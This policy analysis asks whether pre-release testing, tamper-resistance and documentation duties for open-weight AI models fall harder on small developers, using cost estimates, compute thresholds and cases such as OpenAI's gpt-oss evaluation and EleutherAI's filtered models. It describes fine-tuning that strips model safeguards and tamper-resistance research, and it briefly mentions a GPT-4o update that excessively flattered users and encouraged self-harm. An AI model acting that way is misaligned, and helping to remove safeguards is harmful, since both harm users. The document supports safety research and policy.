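# Do heavy pre-release obligations favor large open-weight AI developers over small ones?

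## What the dispute is about and how fixed costs work

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Google and Alibaba publish such models, and so do startups, nonprofits and universities. Some laws and proposals in Europe and the United States would require a developer to test a model, harden it against misuse and document it before publishing the weights. Critics say these pre-release obligations favor large developers, because the work costs a ten-person lab about as much as it costs Meta. Defenders say the rules don't apply to labs that small. Who is right depends on how much each duty costs and which developers each rule covers.

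People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes under standard licenses that grant broad rights, as the law firm Cooley explains in its guide *Unlocking the Weights*, while open-weight models often carry custom terms on commercial use and redistribution. Their developers mostly keep the training data and code private, but the weights alone are enough to run or alter a model.

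### Why the burden comes before release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake after launch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it published the weights, and users download the model from the repository Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Existing copies would still work even if OpenAI took down the download page.

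Developers cannot rely on monitoring or patching once they release a model's weights. A closed developer can watch for abuse, ban an account or put a filter in front of the model, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the filter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that nobody can ensure that all existing copies receive a safety update. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open release with many corporate signatories, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control. Regulators therefore have to set their requirements for the developer before the weights are released.

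Three duties come up often. One is adversarial evaluation, which means testing what a model could do for a determined misuser, including after its safeguards are removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends measuring what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. In practice, testers fine-tune a copy until it stops refusing harmful requests, then give it biology and hacking tasks.

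Tamper-resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive that kind of further training. Current safeguards survive it poorly. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a realistic duty could only require a developer to make safeguards laborious to remove.

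A documentation duty requires a developer to write down, and share or publish, how it built and tested a model and why it judged the model safe. Developers usually do this in a technical report and a "model card", a summary released with the weights. The length of these documents varies a great deal even when no law requires them. When Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's startup, published its first model in July 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

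### The claim and the reply

Training costs alone make it hard for academics, nonprofits and smaller companies to keep pace, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in its study of open models. Critics argue that if the law adds a cost that does not depend on size, the developers with the least money will be the ones who stop releasing models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues similarly that high compliance costs may lead companies that modify other people's models to stay out of the market, or may force them to leave it. Developers who release open models also tend to give their weights away, so they have no sales from which to recover the cost. Meta can absorb the expense and would then face fewer rivals, which is why critics call the obligations regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they govern at the expense of competitors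 or the public.

Defenders reply that a well-drafted rule would not apply to the developers the critics worry about. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed, called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia, "entirely". The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks this kind of exemption is the right structure, but would not let AI labs alone choose the threshold. Defenders can also point to the principle of proportionality in EU law. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) read the principle to mean that a regulator should weigh the burden of a test against the provider's size and capacity. On that reading, even a small developer covered by the rule could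 get a less burdensome test.

The critics' argument holds only if the cost of compliance does not fall in proportion to a developer's size and small developers are in scope. If the cost did fall in proportion, a startup would spend the same share of its budget on compliance as Google does. If small developers were out of scope, the duty could cost $50 million and still do them no direct harm. An argument about the cost of testing therefore does not rebut one about exemptions, or vice versa.

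### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

The relative burden of a fixed cost is that cost divided by the project's training budget. A hypothetical duty costing $1 million would equal 20% of a $5 million budget but 0.2% of a $500 million one, so the relative burden is 100 times greater for the smaller project. For a lab that spends $50,000 fine-tuning someone else's model, the same duty would cost 20 times as much as the fine-tuning.

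Few real duties have a purely fixed cost. If part of the cost grows with the training budget at some rate v, the total is F + vC and the burden is F/C + v. Only F/C puts small developers at a disadvantage, since v is the same for everyone. Mougan and colleagues separate the cost of developing an evaluation (designing the method, building the dataset, connecting it to the provider's systems) from the cost of executing it (compute, time and staff). Development cost looks mostly fixed, because a good set of biology questions costs the same to write whether the model has 8 billion or 800 billion parameters. Execution cost scales at least partly, because bigger models cost more to run and fine-tune. The cost of filtering hazardous text out of the training data looks closer to proportional. Casper and colleagues cite one filter that used less than 1% of the compute of the training run that followed.

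A large releaser can also spread F over many models. With n releases of similar size, the burden falls to F/(nC). Alibaba's Qwen models give a rough idea of n. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner? (2026)*, a benchmark study, tested 12 variants, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. A company with that many models can build a test suite once and reuse it, while a university that releases one model has to assign the suite's full cost to that model. Publicly available tests would narrow the gap, because the small releaser would no longer pay to develop them.

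Money is a poor measure of some burdens, such as the need for expertise. For Inkling and its smaller sibling, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists internal evaluations, a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities, and outside testing by Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. Few people can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and a university group may not be able to hire them even with a grant.

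Delay is another cost. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026 until it finished its safety evaluations. Waiting is plausibly harder for a startup with one model, which must keep paying salaries while rivals publish theirs, than for a company with other products. These two cases cannot establish that, since neither company is small in the relevant sense.

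### Who is in scope

Lawmakers usually decide which models or developers a law covers by setting a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a set value. A compute threshold covers only models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A revenue threshold covers only developers that earn more than a set sum a year. A capability threshold covers only models able to do specified dangerous things, whatever they cost to train.

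Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that developers cut text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's since-rescinded executive order on AI, so the model was in scope only under the EU's rules.

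Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters. Thinking Machines, a startup, trained its first model, Inkling, on 45 trillion tokens. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, so its training compute comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it just over the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, though it was among the most influential open-weight models of its time.

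The defenders could make more of the fact that a compute threshold sets a minimum for C, and so a maximum for F/C. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million. With a threshold at that level, the illustrative $1 million duty would be at most about 1% of the training budget of any model in scope. At the same price per operation, training at a 10^25 threshold would cost about $10 million, and the maximum would be about 10%, which a startup would notice. As computing gets cheaper, the minimum training cost falls and the maximum share rises, unless lawmakers raise the threshold.

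The same paper would extend this protection to derivative models, which are made by further training someone else's published weights. It would count fine-tuning compute only above a set share of the original training compute, such as 15%. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that share would cost more than $15 million, far more than individuals and research centers spend on fine-tuning.

Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless advise against using compute alone. They argue that it predicts risk poorly and that more efficient training methods keep making any fixed threshold outdated, so it works best as an easy-to-apply first filter. They favor generic measures of company size even less. A revenue threshold protects small firms directly, but DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a highly influential and potentially risky model. Such a threshold can also catch a large firm from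 another industry that is only experimenting with AI. It might also catch a university lab if the rule counted the whole university's income, very little of which reaches the lab.

A capability threshold tracks danger most closely, but it is hard to apply in advance. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can't know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. An exemption for less capable models therefore still leaves developers with the smaller cost of showing that a model qualifies. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to expensive ones only if the model does well. A developer with a weak model would then spend little on testing, but a small developer with a strong model would have to pay for the expensive tests too and would gain nothing from the exemption.

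### A different dispute: closed against open

Much of the public argument is about whether safety rules favor companies that keep their weights private over companies that publish them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Trump adviser David Sacks and others had warned of regulatory capture. The suspected winners were closed labs, and the losers would be open releasers of any size. Meta, Google and Nvidia signed the 2026 industry letter alongside the nonprofit EleutherAI and the startup Arcee AI, which makes sense if all of them fear restrictions on open weights. The fact that they all signed isn't evidence that a testing duty would hurt EleutherAI more than Meta.

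AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) shows how much the two disputes can differ. It argues that licensing and liability rules favor closed developers, who keep custody of their models and can control their use, and that exemptions for cheap models do not fix this because they create a "regulatory cliff" for open models near the frontier. That complaint applies to Meta at least as much as to a small lab. Yet the essay calls third-party evaluation before release, with a documented release decision, "relatively straightforward".

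Tamper-resistance duties fall mainly on open developers, because closed developers never release their weights. Adversarial evaluation and documentation duties can apply to closed developers as well. Isolating the effect of size therefore requires comparing a large and a small open developer under the same rule.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Of their makers (Z.AI, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba), only Alibaba has large businesses outside AI. In the US, Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI publish weights, though OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed. Smaller American developers include the startups Thinking Machines and Arcee AI and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).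 Ai2 trains its own models and also builds on those of other developers, as with Tulu 3 8B, which is derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. EleutherAI released its Pythia models fully open, and Swiss universities built Apertus.

The larger developers in this group do not always release the more capable models. Moonshot AI is far smaller than Google, but its Kimi K3 is among the strongest models anyone can download, while some of Google's freely available Gemma models can run on a laptop. A rule with a revenue threshold would cover Google, and one based on capability might well cover Moonshot.

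## Adversarial testing before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI has published one of the more detailed accounts of an adversarial evaluation of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025 with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It ran the tests under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that defines levels of dangerous capability and commits the company to safeguards for highly capable models. Lawmakers who wanted everyone releasing a model to do adversarial evaluation could well start from this example, so it matters what the evaluation involved and who else could afford it.

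### What OpenAI tested

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests and to become as good as possible at either biology or hacking, then tested them. OpenAI did not release these copies. The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who still could not build such a model from scratch. According to the paper, Google and Meta had estimated the harm from some earlier open models by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests.

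Most of the biology questions were harmless in themselves but covered steps where a would-be attacker is likely to get stuck, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. For one new test set, scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used that are not available online, then introduced errors for the model to diagnose. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, contributed four more tests. To test hacking, OpenAI used puzzles from security competitions and five simulated computer networks that the model had to break into.

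The team compared its retrained copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below "High" capability. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and trailed it on the rest. It generally did better than the Chinese models, though often only slightly. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. It fell short of the expert benchmark at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training barely improved its hacking, and it did not break into any of the five networks without help. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even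 the retrained model was below High.

The team did not retrain the Chinese models, because it lacked the capacity to retrain every comparison model. The Chinese models' worst-case scores are therefore probably too low, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. That strengthens the finding that the release added little risk. The comparison with o3 is weaker support, since it depends on OpenAI's own judgment that o3 was below High. It is also hard for others to repeat, because the biology tests used a version of o3 that does not refuse harmful requests, which a university can't get just by asking.

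### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI showed an early draft and unpublished details to three outside reviewers, who were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 22 recommendations and reports that the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, while METR counts eight.

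Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI added the test set built from unpublished procedures because a model might have seen the published ones in training. It replaced an outdated virology test and began reporting refusals separately from failures of ability. It also reran every model on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, after an earlier version overstated scores. OpenAI rejected a proposal to use a more elaborate testing setup throughout because it expected little gain. The retrained model stayed below High after these changes.

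METR's review was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It asked for clear criteria for High capability, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its public statement before publication. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

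### What the testing cost

OpenAI has not published what the evaluation cost. Its documents do describe most of what went into it.

| Input | Published figure | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Biology test sets | 52 unpublished procedures with three questions each; 108 ProtocolQA questions; 350 virology questions | Fixed, and reusable for later models |
| Human experts | 19 PhD scientists to set the benchmark for one test, 12 for another | Fixed for each test set |
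| Hacking tests | More than 100 puzzles for testing, 264 for training, five simulated networks | Fixed, and reusable |
| Outside review | Three reviewers, 22 recommendations | Mostly fixed |
| Researchers' time | None (the paper has five authors) | Mostly fixed |
| Computing for retraining and tests | None | Grows with the model |
| Calendar time | No total; 14 business days to act on METR's advice | Mostly fixed |

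Most of these costs are fixed, and OpenAI had already paid many of them. It had built several of the biology sets for its closed models, and it retrained gpt-oss with the same software it uses for its commercial models. A newcomer would have to buy or build all of that for its first release.

These fixed costs also recur, because tests become too easy to be informative as models improve. OpenAI no longer reports results on high-school-level hacking puzzles for this reason. The cost of replacing such a test depends on how capable models have become, and hardly at all on the size of the developer.

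Except for the training hours, the figures in this rough estimate of the total cost are assumptions, not OpenAI's. Five researchers working for three months at $400,000 a year each would cost $500,000. Specialists' hours might add $150,000 and outside review another $150,000. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. If retraining and testing used 5% as many hours, they would add $210,000. The total is about $1 million, or 24% of the cost of the training run. This could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the range is roughly 8% to 70%. The share of OpenAI's full spending on the model would be lower, since the cost of the training run excludes salaries, data and failed experiments.

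About $800,000 of that estimate is fixed. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer chip-hours to train than the larger model, worth about $450,000, so the fixed part alone would be about 1.8 times its training cost. OpenAI avoided that expense by retraining only the larger model, reasonably judging that the weaker one posed less risk. A university whose only model is the size of gpt-oss-20b would have no larger model to test instead.

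Depending on its wording, a rule could make even computing a fixed cost. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, though they don't say that OpenAI spent that much. If a law required every developer who releases a model to match that attacker's spending, testing would cost at least $1 million whether the model had cost $450,000 or $450 million to train. A rule that set the attacker's budget as a share of the original training compute would be much easier on small developers, but less realistic, because attackers don't have less money when the model is small.

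The burden of delay is harder to estimate. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking both came out while OpenAI was testing, so the company had to extend its comparisons. The new models also made gpt-oss look less exceptional, which strengthened the case for release. A startup delayed by a few weeks can lose its lead. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that in October 2026 Reflection and Mistral had announced scores for new models, but Meta published the weights of a stronger one before either had released its own. Lambert does not attribute their slower releases to safety testing.

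The chip-hours can also be used to estimate whether a compute threshold would have covered gpt-oss-120b. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, and developers often achieve around 40% of that. On those assumptions, the training run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so a rule with that threshold would have exempted the model even though OpenAI thought it worth testing this hard.

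### What other releasers report

Meta took a much cheaper approach with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers that it released in August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes it as distilled from Muse Spark, a larger closed model, meaning Meta trained it to reproduce much of what Muse Spark does. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the card, gives results on six chemistry and biology tests. Meta did not test hacking ability separately for its risk rating. It inferred a rating of "moderate or lower" because Muse Spark, the stronger model, had received that rating. The card describes no test of a copy retrained for misuse.

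Meta argued for releasing Muse Glimmer mainly by comparing it with other companies' models. On SecureBio's virology test, it scored 37.0%, against 33.7% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, 43.5% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 48.0% for Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six tests, and Meta concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats. The argument is sound, but it depends on other companies having already released stronger models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little but together reach a dangerous level.

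A small releaser could copy much of this approach. Running six question sets on a model of this size might take one eight-chip server two days, which would cost less than $1,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This is another rough estimate, and it excludes staff time and access to private tests. But the gap between $1,000 and $1 million is much larger than any plausible error in either figure. A releaser whose model is clearly weaker than those already available can make a reasonable case without spending much.

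Meta did have an advantage that few small releasers share. It had already done the expensive work for its closed model, so it could refer readers to the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for its methods. For its larger open model, Muse Spark Open, Meta added safety training to make the weights more robust against misuse when run without outside filters, according to the model card that Lambert quotes. *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date. Google can also spread costs, since its *Gemma 4 31B* model card covers five variants of Gemma 4.

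The Gemma and Qwen scores on Meta's card come from Meta's own comparison, so they are not evidence of what Google or Alibaba tested before release, or of what a nonprofit such as Ai2 tests. It therefore remains unclear how testing at a giant such as Alibaba compares with testing at a small developer such as Ai2, the comparison that would best isolate the effect of size.

Other cases suggest that, among companies, willingness to test matters at least as much as size. Thinking Machines, a startup, did a fine-tuning study and hired four outside testers for its first models. Z.AI had been publishing models for five years when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but it reported no results on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI puts Z.AI's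 2025 revenue at $105 million, so a $1 million evaluation would have cost about 1% of a year's sales. Z.AI may have run tests that it did not publish. It withheld the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, until it had finished safety evaluations. The company had not grown much in the intervening two months, so something other than size must explain the change.

All of these companies are larger than a university group, though, and a group with a $50,000 budget could not afford such testing even if it were willing. There is also little sign that Meta wants heavier duties to hold off rivals. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models when Meta launched Muse Glimmer.

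### Testing at public expense

If governments did the testing, small developers would not have to pay for it. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), already test some open-weight models with public money. AISI says its technical team has tested more than 30 advanced models, both open and closed.

Mainly large companies get regular access to government testing before release. CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits AISI's close relationships with major developers for fixing weaknesses before AI systems are widely used.

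Among open-weight models, both institutes have concentrated on strong Chinese ones. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI then tested GLM-5.2, which it judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of both models. Choosing models by capability makes sense, since a weak model from a university poses little risk. But if a law required the university to test that model anyway, the institutes would not help it under their current approach.

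Timing is a larger problem, because a test done after release can warn the public but can't satisfy a pre-release obligation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face like any other user and published its findings on July 8, 2026, 22 days after the model's release.

The institutes did better with Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched as an online service on July 16, 2026, with plans to publish the weights by July 27. The institutes released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. Offering a model online before publishing its weights thus gives public testers time to work. In this case the time was short, and the tests covered only hacking. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited the institutes to a selection of their hacking tests.

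CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 was also less demanding than OpenAI's on gpt-oss. CAISI did not test a version with the model's own safeguards removed. A developer required to show what a determined attacker could achieve would still need to pay for the retraining experiments, even with CAISI's report.

Governments may help small developers more by sharing tools than by testing individual models. CAISI has built a public set of 285 hacking challenges. UK AISI maintains Inspect, a software framework that other testers can use, and publishes an overview of ways to monitor and reduce the risks of open-weight models.

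Biology tests require the most expensive expertise and are also the hardest to share. CAISI keeps its sensitive biology questions private, and OpenAI has not published the questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge that it developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Publishing such questions could expose sensitive material and let future models learn the answers in training. A government institute could run private biology tests on a small lab's model before release and report only the result, but it would need enough staff to test many more models than CAISI and AISI now choose to test.

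Hedlin proposes that the US government instead promise to pay American developers whose open-weight frontier models meet set standards for performance and safety. Winners could recover their testing costs, but only after delivering a model. A well-funded startup could borrow against such a promise more easily than a university could.

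## Tamper-resistance on a small budget: EleutherAI's filtered models

A developer can run adversarial tests on a finished model, but tamper-resistance has to be built into the model itself, and nobody yet knows how to make it last. One of the best results so far came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, working with the UK AI Security Institute and researchers at Oxford. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained models on data that contained very little about dangerous biology.

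Most safeguards train a finished model to refuse certain requests or to suppress what it knows. The knowledge stays in the weights, so a little further training brings it back. Filtering happens earlier, on the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires nearly all its knowledge.

### How the filter works

The team started from WMDP, a public collection of scientific papers and test questions that serve as harmless stand-ins for knowledge relevant to weapons. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B language model to search about 15,000 of the biology papers for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then dropped terms that appear mostly in general biology, leaving 6,178.

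Next, a simple program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. In the team's tests, the search caught about 98% of the hazardous papers, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The flagged documents therefore went to a second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labeled examples to tell hazardous text from other writing, including ordinary biology. It scored each document, and the team discarded those that scored above a threshold.

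With this filter, the team trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. For a milder version, they used the second stage near the end of training, when developers switch to higher-quality text, which kept nearly half of the documents flagged in that phase.

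### What filtering cost

Building and running the full filter took 0.83% as many operations as training the model, but it would have added a larger share to the cost. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed above for gpt-oss, filtering would add nearly $6,000 to a training cost of $31,000, or about 18%. A university could afford that, and a developer could probably run the filter on cheaper hardware, since it evidently uses H100s inefficiently.

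The labeled examples are the larger fixed cost. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, over six times the cost of training one of EleutherAI's models. EleutherAI did not have to pay for them, because the collection is available to researchers. EleutherAI also published its filtering code, which spares the next developer much of the work of building a biology filter. If a law required filtering for a danger with no such public collection, a small developer would have to pay experts about as much as Google would to assemble one.

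The research cost more than compliance would because EleutherAI trained many versions of the model to compare them. It did all its pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract. The cloud company CoreWeave donated chips for developing the filters, and the team ran its tampering tests on Isambard, a British research cluster. The study therefore shows that a small developer could afford to use the method, but not that one could have invented it without help.

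A badly written rule could make developers repeat some of the research spending. The team could measure what filtering achieved because it had also trained a matching model on unfiltered data. If a law required the same proof from every developer, each would have to pay for training twice. That cost would be proportional to size, so it would not favor Meta, but it is hard to imagine anyone training a $100 million model twice to comply.

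Large developers had not obviously done better. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all mentioned filtering their training data by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had said precisely what it removed or how well the filter worked. Some smaller developers of biology models do say what they leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the nonprofit Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, including humans, and that the startup EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3-open without many viral proteins.

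### What the filter prevented

Filtering did little or no harm to general ability. Across four standard tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strictest version 55.5% and the milder one 57.9%. On biology questions from WMDP that are hard to answer by guesswork, the unfiltered model scored 43.0%, the strictest version 35.4% and the milder one 34.0%. Random guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed much of the knowledge but not all. On a harder format, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the strictest version did no better than chance.

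The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, or weight updates, of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. That training took them 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 to rent. They argue that someone trying to misuse a model would have more trouble obtaining good enough data than paying for the computing.

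Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information that someone put in the prompt, or that a search tool might retrieve. A second safeguard, added after training, helped with this, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to do little about tendencies that don't depend on knowing particular facts, such as writing toxic text. The models were weak for their size, so we can't tell from the study whether a frontier model would work out some of what a filter had removed.

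A retest in October 2026 weakened the main result. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of EleutherAI's filtered model over the unfiltered one could disappear, or even reverse, under changes that left both models' behavior at release unchanged. The retest covered only about 300 steps, so it doesn't directly contradict the 10,000-step result, but it suggests that some of the resistance came from the original testing method. The researchers also proved mathematically that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in a single step. A developer therefore can't certify that a model is tamper-resistant just by showing that it filtered the training data.

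Rosati and colleagues don't conclude that filtering is useless, and researchers are still finding cheap improvements. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL filtered out medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that pushed the model away from some of the removed text. They trained their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, on five chips. It needed 20 times as much further training as a model that was only filtered before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. That was still only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in its original training.

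### Safeguards added after training

Tamper-resistance would be much easier to require if developers could add it to any finished model. The best-known attempt at this is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied to Meta's Llama 3 8B in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove a safeguard, then adjusts the original weights to make the same attempt less effective. A second objective is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

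The team used eight A100 chips, which rent for a few hundred dollars a day, so many university groups could afford to run TAR on a model of this size. Simulating attacks on a much larger model would cost more, and Tamirisa and colleagues list that as a limitation. After 26 kinds of tampering, the protected model averaged 35.2% on WMDP's biology questions, against 70.5% for the unprotected one. But the safeguard lowered the model's general-knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a much larger drop than EleutherAI's filtering caused.

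Outside researchers later found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and found a software bug that had hidden the variation. They still report consistent resistance for 500 steps. EleutherAI's team considered comparing its filter with TAR but decided against it because they judged TAR compute-intensive and delicate.

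*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test of 21 open-weight models, including one protected with TAR and four with other added safeguards. It measured whether each model would still refuse harmful requests after tampering, scoring its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. For every model, at least one form of tampering pushed the score above 0.74 while leaving general ability largely intact. Because the test measured refusals, it is not evidence against filtering, which removes knowledge. In a review cited by the paper, Casper and colleagues write that developers of such safeguards often report resistance to thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best at several hundred.

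Many researchers have therefore turned to pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. It calls filtering the safer option for now because robust safeguards don't exist for finished models.

### Modular training

A newer method lets a developer remove knowledge by deleting part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), by the software company AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a model with a separate compartment for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. During training, the virology compartment always learns from virology text, while the rest of the model learns from it only part of the time. Deleting the compartment afterwards leaves a model about as poor at virology as one that never saw the text.

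In the main experiment, one training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. A company that wanted to sell the full model to vetted laboratories and publish a reduced one would save a lot. EleutherAI wanted only the reduced model, which filtering produces in one run. The main saving therefore goes to developers with several products, who tend to be large.

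Small developers might gain more from modular training's better handling of missing labels. When the team labeled only half of the data, the filtered models performed on the removed subjects like a normal model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for the modular models. This would help a lab that can't pay experts to label everything.

A small developer could have afforded these experiments. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and training it once at EleutherAI's efficiency would cost about $4,000, though Anthropic supplied the computing for this part of the work. The team tested resistance with only about half a million tokens of further training, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Larger models fell further behind their unfiltered equivalents on the removed subjects than smaller models did, which is encouraging,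 but Roland and colleagues note that the larger models still knew more about those subjects.

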